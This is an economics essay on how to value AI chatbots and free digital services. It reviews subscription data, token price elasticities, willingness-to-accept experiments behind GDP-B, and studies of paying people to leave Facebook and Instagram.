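About 3% of Bank of America's customer households were paying for an AI service in early 2026, and the median payment was $20 a month, according to Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026). PNC Bank puts the share of American households at about 2%, according to CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*. The banks differ more on growth. PNC reports a rise of roughly 155% in a year, while the number of paying households at Bank of America was only 38% above its 2024 average. Bank of America searches card and bank payments for the names of AI companies, so it probably misses subscriptions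 that employers pay for or that Apple or Google bills through an app store.

Far more people use chatbots than pay for them. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 44% of American adults said in February that they used ChatGPT. An enthusiast interviewed by New England Public Media (2026) pays $40 a month for ChatGPT and Gemini together but believes free AI is good enough for most people.

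The free chatbot, used by 44% of people, and the $20 subscription, bought by 3%, are different products, so these figures are not two points on one demand curve. Suppose a student values the paid version at $30 a month and the free version at $25. She won't pay $20 for an extra $5 of value, even though a chatbot is worth more than $20 to her. Subscription purchases therefore measure only what people will pay for the improvement over the free version.

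Competition between chatbots creates a similar problem. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed people from online technology communities and found that 82% of the 170 active users who gave complete answers used at least two chatbots. If one company started charging, many such users would move to another, so their response would be a poor measure of what they would lose without any chatbot. OpenAI or Google could offer random discounts on subscriptions and measure the response as cleanly as Cohen and colleagues did. No such estimate seems to be public, and one would still leave out the value of the free version.

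### Buyers who pay by the token

Businesses and software developers face prices that vary. They pay for AI by the token, a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. Most of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can switch between hundreds of models with a tiny change to their code.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, compared companies that sell access to the same open-source model at different prices. Their preferred estimate of the price elasticity is −1.11, but it mostly reflects customers switching sellers. OpenRouter's software also automatically sends some requests to cheaper sellers, so the elasticity of total use must be closer to zero.

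Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student thesis at New York University, had almost no price changes to study because most models keep their launch price. Lisk therefore grouped each company's models into flagship, balanced and value tiers and followed the average price of each tier, which also changes when customers switch models within it. The elasticity was −0.78, assuming that the potential market is twice as large as OpenRouter's actual use. If it is only one and a half times as large, the elasticity becomes −1.10, and nobody knows which assumption is right.

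Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, compared the market shares of models with similar abilities but different prices and found an elasticity of about −0.7. They had hoped to use the arrival of very cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 as a natural experiment, but the same calculation gave similar answers for eight-week periods in which nothing comparable had happened. Their figure therefore describes a pattern across models and may not measure how buyers respond to price. If expensive models have advantages that benchmarks miss, buyers will look less sensitive to price than they are. The figure is also suspect because a company whose customers had an elasticity of −0.7 could earn more by raising its price and selling less, so it should already have done so.

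| Estimate | Price differences used | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, UberX rides | Rounding of surge fares | −0.55 |
| Demirer and colleagues, AI tokens | Same model, different sellers | −1.11 |
| Lisk, AI tokens | Average price of each company's model tiers | −0.78 or −1.10 |
| Zhang and colleagues, AI tokens | Different models of similar ability | about −0.7 |

A set of discounts in the summer of 2026 came closer to an experiment. From 27 July, OpenRouter took 50% off two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Terra and Luna. Three days later OpenAI cut its own list prices, bringing the combined discounts to 60% for Terra and 90% for Luna. A third version, Sol, had no discount at first and served as the comparison. *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that Sol's use rose only from 71.2 billion to 79.1 billion tokens a day before it got its own 50% discount on 17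 August, then jumped immediately. Buyers respond quickly to price, but some of the increase may not be new demand for AI, because buyers may have switched from buying directly from OpenAI or from using another company's model.

Other evidence suggests that total demand responds less to price. *State of AI (2026)*, a study of 100 trillion tokens sold through OpenRouter, describes demand as inelastic overall, although some very cheap models attracted many new uses. Ara Khazarian, chief economist at the corporate-card company Ramp, told Fortune (2026) that cheaper tokens had not led to a surge in demand for the best models.

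### Why a price cut is easier to value than AI as a whole

The uncertainty about these elasticities matters enormously for total surplus. If the elasticity stays the same all the way up the demand curve, and ε is its size without the minus sign, then

surplus per dollar spent = 1 / (ε − 1)

If the elasticity ε is 1.5, buyers get $2 of surplus for each dollar they spend. At 1.1 they get $10. At 1 or below, the formula gives an infinite surplus, because it assumes that customers would never cut their spending as the price rose. Real customers have budgets, so their actual surplus depends on what they would do at prices nobody has charged. Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the elasticity at many fares and stopping at 4.9 times the normal fare.

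The gain from a price *cut* is much easier to estimate, because even a large disagreement about elasticity makes only a small difference to it. If the price of tokens halves, a firm that was spending $100 a month saves $50 a month on what it already buys. Including the extra tokens it would now use, its total monthly gain is $63 if the elasticity is −0.7 and $72 if it is −1.1.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the token price of a given level of ability fell by about 70% a year between early 2024 and late 2026, mainly because better models arrived at similar prices. The average price buyers paid per token fell by only 17% a year because many moved to better models. Those buyers are mostly businesses, and consumers share in the savings only where competition forces firms to pass them on. The median subscription payment among Bank of America's households rose by 10.4% in the year to February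 2026, so whatever subscribers gained came as better models or more use.

### Who buys the things that get cheaper

A fall in prices helps people in proportion to how much they buy. In *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations*, Jaravel (2018) used scanner data from American shops between 2004 and 2015 to compare price increases across income groups. Prices rose 0.66 percentage points a year faster for the poorest fifth of households than for the richest fifth. When Jaravel also counted the benefit of new products, the gap widened to 0.88 points. In data covering everything households buy, the gap was 0.37 points.

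Even the smallest of these gaps adds up to about 4% over 11 years, so if both groups' money incomes had grown at the same rate, the poorest fifth would have ended the period worse off by about that much relative to the richest. Real wages calculated with a single price index for everyone do not reflect this difference.

Jaravel's explanation is that firms innovate where demand is growing. Incomes rose fastest at the top, so spending grew on the things richer households buy, and firms brought out more new products for them, such as craft beers. Established brands in those markets then faced more competition and held their prices down, whereas in the textbook short run higher demand pushes prices up. To test his explanation, Jaravel used a "shift-share" design, which predicts demand growth for each kind of product from who used to buy it and how much those groups have grown since. Products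 with faster predicted growth had more new varieties and lower inflation. Jaravel estimates that this process explains more than half of the inflation gap.

These data cover groceries and household goods before generative AI, so they apply to chatbots only by analogy. The analogy has some support, because among Bank of America customers, households earning more than $125,000 a year are the most likely to pay for AI, and 7% of paying households spend over $100 a month. Companies therefore have a reason to design their best products for these customers. But the price cuts of July 2026 favoured cheaper models. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), OpenAI cut the price of Luna, the cheapest version, by roughly 80% and that of Terra, the mid-range version, by 20%, but did not change the price of Sol, the most powerful. Unlike a brewer, an AI company can also put a model built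 for professionals into a free product at little extra cost.

### What the AI build-out has made more expensive

AI has also raised some prices. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the data-centre boom had pushed up the prices of goods used in data centres, such as memory chips. Software prices have risen too, perhaps partly because companies have added AI features, which some customers may not want. Together these effects were large enough to raise headline inflation. The economists expect that some prices may rise further for a time, while demand exceeds production capacity.

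Phones and computers also need memory chips, so their makers face higher costs and are likely to pass some of them on to buyers. The same extra cost is a larger share of the price of a cheap phone than of an expensive one, so people who rely on cheap phones would be affected most.

More expensive memory could cancel much of the gain for someone who gets little out of AI. A pensioner might value a free chatbot at $2 a month and buy a phone every three years. If memory prices added $36 to the cost of the phone, she would pay an extra $1 a month, half of what the chatbot is worth to her. The same $1 would matter little to a student who values the chatbot at $30 a month.

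Statisticians record such price rises in the price index, so the rises already lower measured real wages. But a survey that asks people what a chatbot is worth to them can't measure these price rises, so adding up the answers gives the benefit of chatbots rather than consumers' net gain from AI. The difference is greatest for people who don't use chatbots, since they face the higher prices without benefiting as users. In Pew Research Center's survey, only 19% of Americans aged 65 or over said they used ChatGPT.

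## Asking people what they would take to give up search, email and Facebook

Researchers can't observe how users respond to price when a service is always free, but they can offer users money to give it up. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, made such offers to Facebook users, then asked tens of thousands of people similar questions about search engines, email and other online services. They arrived at the widely quoted figure of $17,530 a year for search engines. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to generative AI, so the method's faults matter for the AI estimates too.

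### One offer per person

In the Facebook experiment, each person chose between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a sum of money. Economists call this a single binary choice experiment. The researchers drew the sum at random from twelve amounts: $1, every multiple of $10 from $10 to $100, and $1,000. In the summer of 2016, 1,497 American Facebook users took part, and another 1,388 took part a year later.

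The researchers told participants that they would pick one person in every 200 and carry out that person's choice. If that person had accepted the offer, they had to stay off Facebook for 30 days, which the researchers checked remotely, before receiving the money. This made the question incentivised, meaning that participants could lose out by lying. For example, a woman who would need $40 to give up Facebook can't raise her offer by refusing, because the sum is fixed. If she refuses $60, she may miss a gain of $20, and if she accepts $20, she may end up $20 worse off. Her best answer is the honest one, however small her chance of being picked.

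The median amount users would accept to give up Facebook (their willingness to accept, or WTA) was $48.49 a month in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017. The drop may be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely ($32 to $72 in 2016 and $27 to $52 in 2017). Users who spent more time on Facebook, had more friends there or posted more often wanted more money, as one would expect if the answers reflect real value. Those who also used Instagram or YouTube wanted less.

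### From accepted and refused offers to a median

A single answer reveals little. Someone who refuses $30 has a WTA above $30, but it could be $31 or $3,000. The researchers learn more from the share of people who keep Facebook at each offer, and they use a logit model to draw a smooth curve through those shares:

ln[s / (1 − s)] = a − b ln E

E is the offer, s is the share of people who keep Facebook at that offer, and a and b are numbers that the computer chooses to fit the answers best. At the median, s is one half, so s / (1 − s) is 1 and its logarithm is zero. The equation then gives

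median = e^(a/b)

With both years combined, the median was $42.17, and just over a fifth of users turned down $1,000. A curve with a = 1.64 and b = 0.438 roughly fits both figures.

| Monthly offer | Share who keep Facebook on this curve |
|---|---|
| $1 | 84% |
| $10 | 65% |
| $42 | 50% |
| $100 | 41% |
| $1,000 | 20% |

The curve is very flat. Raising the offer from $10 to $100 persuades only another 24 people in every hundred to give up Facebook, so a small error in the shares moves the median a long way. If three more people in every hundred had kept Facebook at each offer near the middle, the median would have been about $55 instead of $42. This is why the median's confidence interval runs from $33 to $54 even with almost 2,900 participants. The average is far less stable than the median because, with a curve this flat, it depends on the highest offer the researchers include.

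### Search engines at $17,530 a year

For other services, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Google Surveys, which cost as little as ten cents an answer. They asked 64,940 people whether they would give up a whole category of service, such as all search engines, for a year. The choices were hypothetical, so nobody received money or lost access.

| Category | Median WTA per year, 2016 | Median WTA per year, 2017 | 95% confidence interval, 2017 |
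|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | $14,760 | $17,530 | $13,947 to $22,080 |
| Email | $6,139 | $8,414 | $6,886 to $10,218 |
| Maps | $2,693 | $3,648 | $2,687 to $5,051 |
| Video | $991 | $1,173 | $940 to $1,490 |
| Online shopping | $634 | $842 | $700 to $1,020 |
| Social media | $205 | $322 | $240 to $432 |
| Music | $140 | $168 | $129 to $217 |
| Messaging | $135 | $155 | $114 to $210 |

Marginal Revolution's *The value of Facebook and other digital services* (2018) called it hard to believe that search engines are worth more than $17,000 a year. *Valuation of Digital Platforms* (2024), another choice experiment, put the average value of Google at €121 a week, or about €6,300 a year. That is a lot of money, but far less than the $17,530 estimate for search engines.

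Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the values are high because many people need search and email for their jobs, and because someone who loses a whole category has no close substitute. The first reason means that part of these sums is pay, which the national accounts already include.

### WhatsApp and phone cameras in a Dutch laboratory

Facebook is unusual because researchers can check remotely when someone last logged in. To test other services with real stakes, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues brought 426 students into a laboratory at a Dutch university in 2017, as they describe in an early draft of *GDP-B* (2019). Each student decided on eight services, with offers between €1 and €500 for a month without each one. One student in fifty had one of those decisions carried out. To enforce the decision, the researchers replaced the student's password with a random code in a sealed envelope,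 and they could also check the usage statistics on the student's phone.

The median student wanted €535.73 to go without WhatsApp, €96.80 for Facebook, €59.16 for digital maps and €6.79 for Instagram. The median was about €2 each for Snapchat and LinkedIn, and €0.18 for Skype, although 71% of the students used Skype. The median student didn't use Twitter and valued it at zero.

The WhatsApp figure is higher than the top offer of €500, so it is an extrapolation from the logit model. Its confidence interval runs from €270 to €1,141. In interviews afterwards, students explained that their friends, family and classmates all organised their lives on WhatsApp. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that an individual would lose much less if the whole group could move to another app together.

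The team used a different procedure to value smartphone cameras. Each of 213 students named the smallest sum they would accept to lose the use of their phone's cameras for a month. A lottery then drew a random price. If the price was above the student's figure, the student gave up the cameras and received the price rather than the figure they had named. Otherwise, the student kept the cameras and received nothing. Students couldn't raise the payment by naming a false figure, so honesty was again the best strategy. The choice counted for one student in fifty, and the researchers covered the lenses of those who gave up their cameras with signed tape that broke if anyone peeled it off.

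The median bid was €100, but students favoured round numbers. The share willing to give up their cameras was 41% at exactly €100 and 54% at one cent more. Fitting a smooth curve to the bids gave a median of €68.13 a month, with a confidence interval from €34 to €137. A set of cameras cost about $20 to $35 to manufacture, so even €34 a month implies a large surplus over a year.

### GDP-B: from one person's answer to national growth

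Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *GDP-B*, use such valuations to build a companion to GDP that adds the benefits of new and free goods. They start from a standard way of valuing a change in what people consume, which multiplies the change in quantity by the average of the old and new prices:

gain = ½(p₀ + p₁)(q₁ − q₀)

Here p₀ and q₀ are the price and quantity in the earlier year, and p₁ and q₁ are those in the later year. For a new good, q₀ is zero, and p₀ doesn't exist because nobody sold it. Economists since John Hicks in 1940 have filled the gap with the reservation price. Call it r, in the later year's dollars. For a free good, the user's valuation, v, stands in for the later price. One year of access counts as a quantity of 1, so

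gain = ½(r + v) = v + ½(r − v)

The first part, v, is the amount the accounts would include if the user paid v for the service. The second part is the triangle between v and the reservation price, which the accounts would leave out even for a paid product. The amount to add to growth is approximately the gain of all users divided by the earlier year's GDP, with both in the later year's dollars.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023), in a manuscript of *GDP-B*, work through the case of Facebook between 2003, before it existed, and 2017. The median of $42.17 a month makes v about $506 a year. To find r, they drew a straight line through the offers and the shares of people who kept Facebook, and extended it to the point where nobody would. That gave $2,152 in 2003 dollars, or about $2,792 in 2017 dollars. The triangle is then

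½ × ($2,792 − $506) = $1,143 per user

With 202 million American users, the total is $231 billion. American GDP in 2003 was $11.5 trillion, or about $14.9 trillion in 2017 dollars. Facebook therefore adds 1.54 percentage points to growth over the 14 years to 2017, or 0.11 points a year, compared with average official growth of 1.83% a year.

This calculation counts only the triangle. Including v, which is also in the formula, would add another 0.68 points over the period. A second method, which the team calls total income, counts only v. It adds $506 for each of the 202 million users, about $102 billion, to GDP in 2017 and compares the result with GDP in 2003. By this method, Facebook contributes 0.05 points a year, the lower end of the team's range.

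The lower figure, $506, is easier to defend. It is the amount the median user would need to give up the whole service, so it already includes that user's entire gain. The $2,792 comes from the top of the demand curve and reflects the most attached users. It is also very sensitive to which answers the researchers include. They left out the $1 and $1,000 offers because a few careless answers at the extremes can change the slope of the fitted line.

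| How the reservation price is chosen | Reservation price, 2003 dollars | Facebook's contribution, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the median valuation, a rule from a study of breakfast cereal | $780 | 0.02 |
| Straight line, without the two extreme offers | $2,152 | 0.11 |
| Straight line, with all twelve offers | $8,126 | 0.48 |

The first and last contributions come from putting the team's alternative reservation prices into the same formula, so two of the twelve offers can change the answer more than fourfold. *The Digital Economy, GDP and Consumer Welfare*, an earlier paper by the team, put Facebook's contribution at nearly 0.5 points a year, about the same as in the last row.

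The $1,143 is the gain per user in the single year 2017 compared with 2003, so the weekly benefit is about $22. Kevin Fox, one of the team, defended the size of the estimate in BusinessThink's *How to measure the value of free in the digital economy* by saying that it comes to $1.57 a week per user, less than a cup of coffee. But that figure is $1,143 divided by 14 years as well as by 52 weeks, which gives the average amount by which the weekly benefit grew each year.

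The Dutch growth figures contain a plainer error. The 2019 draft estimated that WhatsApp added 4.1 points of growth a year, if ten million Dutch people valued it as the students did, and that smartphone cameras added about 0.6 points. Both figures appear to compare a full year of benefits with one quarter of GDP. Dividing by four brings WhatsApp down to about 1 point, which would still have doubled the country's growth over those nine years. The 2023 manuscript corrects the mistake in its calculation for cameras and gets 0.21 points, but its abstract still gives 0.63, the figure Collis repeats. Even 0.21 is too high, because the team multiplied the monthly value by four to get a quarterly value. Multiplying by three gives about 0.16 points.

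The team also answers several objections of principle. Advertising pays for Facebook and is already counted in GDP, but advertisers pay for how many people see an advertisement, not how much those people enjoy the service. Users also give up their data and attention, but anyone who minds this will ask for less money to leave, so the answers already take it into account. The hardest objection for a statistician is that all consumption in the accounts needs matching production. *A Note on the Value of Free Services* (2019), by Paul Schreyer of the OECD, fits the team's results into a framework of production, income and spending. He suggests that users are the producers, combining their time and devices with the free service to make their own leisure.

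### Imaginary offers and real ones

The Facebook and laboratory experiments had real stakes, but the $17,530 figure for search engines came from hypothetical choices. Lee (2023), in *Cheap Talk with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested how far hypothetical answers differ from real ones. In one experiment, participants chose whether to keep $5 or donate it to children with cancer. When the choice was hypothetical, 61.3% said they would donate, compared with 29.7% who donated when it was real.

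For Facebook, the error was in the opposite direction. Lee asked people how much money they would accept to leave it for a week and compared several ways of getting more honest answers to hypothetical questions. With "cheap talk", the researcher explains hypothetical bias to participants and asks them to answer as if the choice were real. The "Bayesian Truth Serum" pays a bonus for answers that turn out to be more common than other participants predicted, which rewards truthful answers. Lee also combined the two.

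| Version of the question | Median WTA for a week without Facebook |
|---|---|
| Hypothetical | $4.94 |
| Hypothetical, with the truth serum | $5.03 |
| Hypothetical, with cheap talk | $10.64 |
| Hypothetical, with both | $11.58 |
| Hypothetical, with both, and imagining that researchers check | $15.00 |
| Real money | $15.61 |

People asked for three times as much to quit Facebook for a week when they might really have to do it as when the choice was hypothetical. The bonus alone made almost no difference, which suggests that most participants weren't lying and simply misjudged what they would do.

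Using real money also biases the answers upward. Participants in the real-money version knew that researchers would monitor their accounts, and some of the $15.61 was payment for that intrusion. When Lee asked people to imagine the monitoring as well, their answers rose from $11.58 to $15.00, close to the real-money figure. About a quarter of the real-money value may therefore be payment for being monitored. If the same holds for the American experiment of 2016 and 2017, the $42 median is somewhat too high.

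Lee also used the combined method to estimate the value of AI before most people used chatbots. Lee asked about 12 everyday services that rely on AI, such as instant fraud alerts from a credit card company, and put their total value at $189.1 billion a year in the United States, or 0.74% of GDP in 2022.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that their hypothetical values may be biased, but argue that the bias matters less for changes. If people exaggerate by the same proportion every year, percentage growth in the values is still correct. Their own results give little support to this. In the hypothetical surveys, the value of social media rose by 57% between 2016 and 2017, while the real-money value of Facebook, the largest social network, fell by 22%. The two samples differ and both estimates are imprecise, but the changes are in opposite directions. Over the same year, the eight hypothetical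 values together rose by more than $6,500 per person, and it is hard to think of improvements in search engines and email that would explain such an increase.

Valuations can also change a great deal with circumstances. Wang and Jamison (2021), in *Valuation of Digital Goods During the Coronavirus Outbreak in the United States*, surveyed people during the pandemic and found values about five times as high as those of 2016 and 2017. Much of the increase must be real, since lockdowns moved work and friendship online, but such large swings make these valuations a shaky basis for a yearly statistic.

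### What people would pay and what they would accept

All of these medians measure WTA, but a comparison with lost pay needs willingness to pay (WTP). The 2019 study includes rarely quoted evidence on how much the two differ. To check their results, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also showed people short lists of losses and asked which was the worst and which was the least bad. The lists mixed services with pay cuts, so one list might include both a year without email and earning $500 less that year. Accepting a pay cut to keep email is a way of paying for it, and the researchers acknowledge that these answers are closer to WTP.

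| A year without | Pay cuts on either side of it in the ranking | Median WTA, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines | $500 and $1,000 | $17,530 |
| Email | $500 and $1,000 | $8,414 |
| Online shopping | $100 and $500 | $842 |
| Online maps | $10 and $100 | $3,648 |
| Video streaming | $10 and $100 | $1,173 |
| All internet access | $1,000 and $5,000 | not asked |

On average, people ranked losing $1,000 of pay as worse than losing every search engine for a year, yet the median person wanted $17,530 to give search engines up. The amount people asked for was therefore at least 17 times the value implied by the ranking, and for maps it was at least 36 times. The researchers stress that the two sets of values have a correlation of 0.911, but a correlation only measures whether the services have a similar order and proportion in both sets. It would be just as high if every value in one set were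 twenty times the value in the other.

Income can't explain a gap this wide. Suppose someone earns $60,000 a year and search engines make each dollar go 29% further. She would want about $17,500 to give them up, and she would pay up to about $13,600 to keep them. The rest of the gap must come from how people answer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, citing the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's article *Valuing Facebook*, suggest that people used to getting a service free may name a low price in protest. People also tend to dislike losing something they have more than they like gaining it, which raises WTA.

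The pay-cut rankings have faults too. People ranked earning $10 less in a year as worse than a year without air travel, and earning $1 less as worse than a year without Wikipedia. Some of them never fly or use Wikipedia, but it also seems likely that a pay cut of any size annoys people. If so, the rankings undervalue the services, and true willingness to pay for search engines lies between $1,000 and $13,600. This uncertainty matters when comparing free services with wages. A worker whose pay fell by $5,000 in the year search engines arrived would be better off overall if search were worth $13,600 to them, but much worse off if it were worth $1,000.

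### Why the values don't add up

The eight medians for 2017 sum to $32,252 a year. *GDP-B*, a set of conference slides (Brynjolfsson, 2025), gives a newer total of $900 a month for 24 categories of digital service. That is about 18% of average income in the United States, which implies an income of about $60,000 a year. The 2017 total would be more than half of that income, though it covers only eight categories.

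Each question is about giving up one service while keeping all the others, so the sum of the answers can be lower or higher than the value of the whole set. The sum is too low when services can replace each other. Suppose a student looks things up with either a search engine or an online encyclopedia. She would want $5 a month to give up either one, because she could use the other, but $40 to give up both. Adding her two answers gives only $10. The sum is too high when services depend on each other. If she uses email and an online calendar together, and neither is useful to her alone, she would want $20 a month to give up either one and still only $20 to give up both. Adding her answers gives $40.

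Asking about a whole category, such as all maps instead of Google Maps alone, accounts for substitutes within that category. Brynjolfsson says the $900 total does this but does not account for substitution between categories, such as getting news from social media instead of news sites. As a rough check across categories, the pay-cut rankings put search, email, shopping, maps, video, music and Facebook at a combined $1,100 to $2,900 or so a year, and all internet access at $1,000 to $5,000. These ranges are wide but compatible, so the implausible size of the 2017 total probably comes mostly from asking for WTA in a hypothetical survey, and less from adding up categories.

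Brynjolfsson and colleagues also defend their total on the grounds that it is close to an estimate based on the quality-adjusted prices of phones and computers and how intensively people use them. They argue, too, that "it is better to be approximately correct than precisely wrong". That is a good reason to prefer some estimate to the zero counted in GDP, but a weaker reason to add the estimate to people's wages, where an error of ten or twenty times would outweigh the wages.

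The problem grows as the surveys cover more goods. Brynjolfsson's team has extended its surveys to more than 200 ordinary purchases and necessities, including beef, cars, running water and electricity, as a step towards a regular GDP-B. Some preliminary results are encouraging, such as the very low values people gave to apps that don't exist. But 47 items had a median WTA above $100. If those are monthly values, like the digital ones, they add up to at least $4,700 a month, nearly all of average income, without counting the other 203 items. The value for ChatGPT was $25 a month, about the same as for eating bananas.

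## Paying people to leave Facebook: what happened to their valuations

People who use Facebook every day may overestimate how much they would miss it. If so, their willingness to accept (WTA), the payment they would require to give it up, overstates what Facebook is worth to them. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) tested this by paying people to leave Facebook for four weeks and then asking for their WTA again.

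### Four weeks without Facebook

The researchers recruited 2,743 American users through Facebook advertisements and asked each for the smallest sum they would accept to deactivate their account for four weeks. The median was $100, more than twice the $42 a month that Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found in 2016 and 2017.

About 61% of the users asked for less than $102 to leave Facebook. The researchers paid a randomly chosen group of these people to leave for the four weeks before the US midterm elections of November 2018, while the others kept using it as usual. Because the groups were chosen at random, later differences between them should reflect the absence of Facebook.

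Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day. People said they spent less time online overall and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They knew less about the news than those who stayed, and their political views were less polarised. They were also slightly happier and more satisfied with their lives, and slightly less anxious and depressed. Their overall well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone in the middle of a ranking of 100 people up about four places.

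When the four weeks were over, the researchers asked both groups how much money they would accept to stay away for another four. Time away from Facebook had lowered people's valuations by up to 14%. Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report, gives this as a fall in the median from $100 to about $86. Several weeks later, people who had left were still using Facebook less than the others, and more of them had deleted the app from their phones.

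### What the 14% corrects, and what it leaves out

The right valuation depends on how long the loss lasts. A user's habit has no time to fade during an evening's outage, so the price he named as a current user is a fair guide to his loss. If Facebook closes for good, he will get used to living without it, and the price he names after a month away is a better guide.

Some of the fall in valuations, however, may reflect a real loss rather than the correction of a mistake. If a man's friends stop sharing their news with him while he is away, Facebook is worth less to him when he returns. He would then accept less money to leave again, though his first price may have been accurate.

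The 14% correction may also be too small. Sunstein suggests that people may have remembered the first sum they named and adjusted it only a little. The experiment also included only people who had asked for less than $102, so nobody knows how a month away would have changed the valuations of the other 39%, who account for a large part of Facebook's total surplus because they named the highest prices. Their valuations might have fallen further if they were the most attached to Facebook out of habit, or hardly moved if they relied on it to run a business or keep in touch with relatives abroad.

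### Habit and self-control

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) separates two reasons people may use an app more than they would like. One is habit, where using an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow. The other is a lack of self-control, where people use an app more than they would have chosen in advance.

Their experiment ran from March to July 2020 with about 2,000 American adults who had Android phones. An app recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which averaged 153 minutes a day at the start. The researchers offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They separately gave a random 60% a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps. Most of these people could not immediately override a limit they had reached.

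The bonus cut app use by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments ended, people who had received the bonus still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than those who had not, and over the next three weeks, 12 minutes less. We would expect this if the apps are habit-forming.

Participants were not paid to set time limits, but 78% of those who had the tool for setting them chose limits that restricted their use and kept them until the end. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. People who already used their phones exactly as much as they wanted would have no reason to set such limits. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

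The researchers then built a model to estimate how much use would fall in the long run if people had no problems with self-control. In its simpler version, the time x that a person spends on the apps in a three-week period is

x = (ξ + ζs + γ − p) / b

Here ξ is how much the person likes the apps, p is the price of an hour on them, and b measures how strongly use responds to price. The strength of the person's habit is s, and ζ is its effect on how much they want the apps. Temptation, γ, is the extra pull that people feel in the moment but would not have chosen to act on. Habit carries over from one period to the next:

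next period's s = ρ(s + x)

A higher ρ means that habits fade more slowly.

In the experiment, a price of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes, or 0.93 hours, so b is about $2.68. Time limits cut use by 24.3 minutes in the first three weeks, so temptation is worth 2.68 × 24.3/60, or about $1.09 an hour. A tax of that size would reduce people's use to what they would have chosen in advance.

Habit then multiplies the effect. One extra minute a day in one period leads to 0.34 extra minutes in the next, 0.10 in the one after and less each time, adding up to about 0.49. Those minutes strengthen the habit in turn, so the long-run effect of removing temptation is

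24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

This is 31% of the original 153 minutes and is the basis for the researchers' finding that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. In a June 2026 brief for The Hamilton Project, they put the share at about a third.

The 31% is a model's estimate of a long run that nobody observed. In the model, the effect of time limits grows as habits weaken, but in the experiment it shrank slightly. The 16% is therefore the safer figure for what limits achieve, although it could be too low if limits remove only some of the temptation. Most of the researchers' alternative assumptions gave estimates above 31%. The participants were volunteers in the early months of the pandemic, and the researchers encouraged them to set limits that matched their ideal screen time. People who found the same tool in an app store would probably use it less.

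### A third of the time is not a third of the value

It would be a mistake to cut a third off the consumer surplus from social media because self-control problems cause a third of its use. The minutes that people would give up are the ones they value least. On a demand curve, the loss from overuse is a triangle:

½ × (24.3/60) × $1.09 ≈ $0.22 a day

The loss from overuse on all six kinds of app comes to $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $19.2 billion a year for 240 million American users. The median user in the 2018 experiment wanted $100 to give up Facebook alone for four weeks, which is $75 for three weeks. The loss is about 6% of that $75.

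Allcott and colleagues call this calculation incomplete because they couldn't measure how past use directly affects well-being. The loss is larger than the triangle if years of heavy use leave people lonelier or less able to concentrate, and smaller if the time builds friendships.

Habit may distort valuations more than temptation does. Participants predicted quite accurately that the bonus would lower their use even after it ended. Yet when they learned of the bonus three weeks in advance, they cut back by only 12% of what the model predicts for someone who takes habits fully into account. Similarly, a user who names a price for a month without Facebook may know that habits fade but still price all four weeks as if the habit would stay as strong as it is today.

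### A larger experiment with Facebook and Instagram

The 2018 experiment was too small to measure effects on mood precisely. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger version, run before the 2020 presidential election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Independent academics worked with researchers at Meta, which owns both services, but had the final say over the analysis and the text.

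The team offered a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. The others received $25 to stay off for the first week, so that everyone knew they were in a study about leaving social media. At the end, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

| Experiment | Reduction in daily use | Improvement in reported well-being |
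|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 60 minutes | 0.09 standard deviations |
| Facebook, 2020 | 37 minutes (phone app only) | 0.060 standard deviations |
| Instagram, 2020 | 20 minutes (phone app only) | 0.041 standard deviations |

The average effect in 2020 was equal to about 4 in every 100 people feeling happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result is less certain because it is not statistically significant by the usual standard after the team adjusts for the many other outcomes they tested. The largest Instagram effect, 0.111 standard deviations, was among women aged 18 to 24, but the team had not planned that comparison in advance.

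Other experiments point to effects of a similar size. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being and informational treatments do little* reports a trial during the 2022 French presidential election. Pooling its results with earlier ones gave an estimated 0.05 standard deviation increase in well-being from leaving Facebook.

The 2020 experiment also changes the picture of how people spend the time they gain. The 2018 evidence relied on participants' memories, but in 2020 some participants let the team track their phones. About three quarters of the time people saved on Facebook went to other apps, as did all of the time they saved on Instagram. Their improved mood therefore can't have come mainly from using their phones less. This also means the experiments compare Facebook with TikTok, YouTube and other apps, and don't measure the value of social media as a whole.

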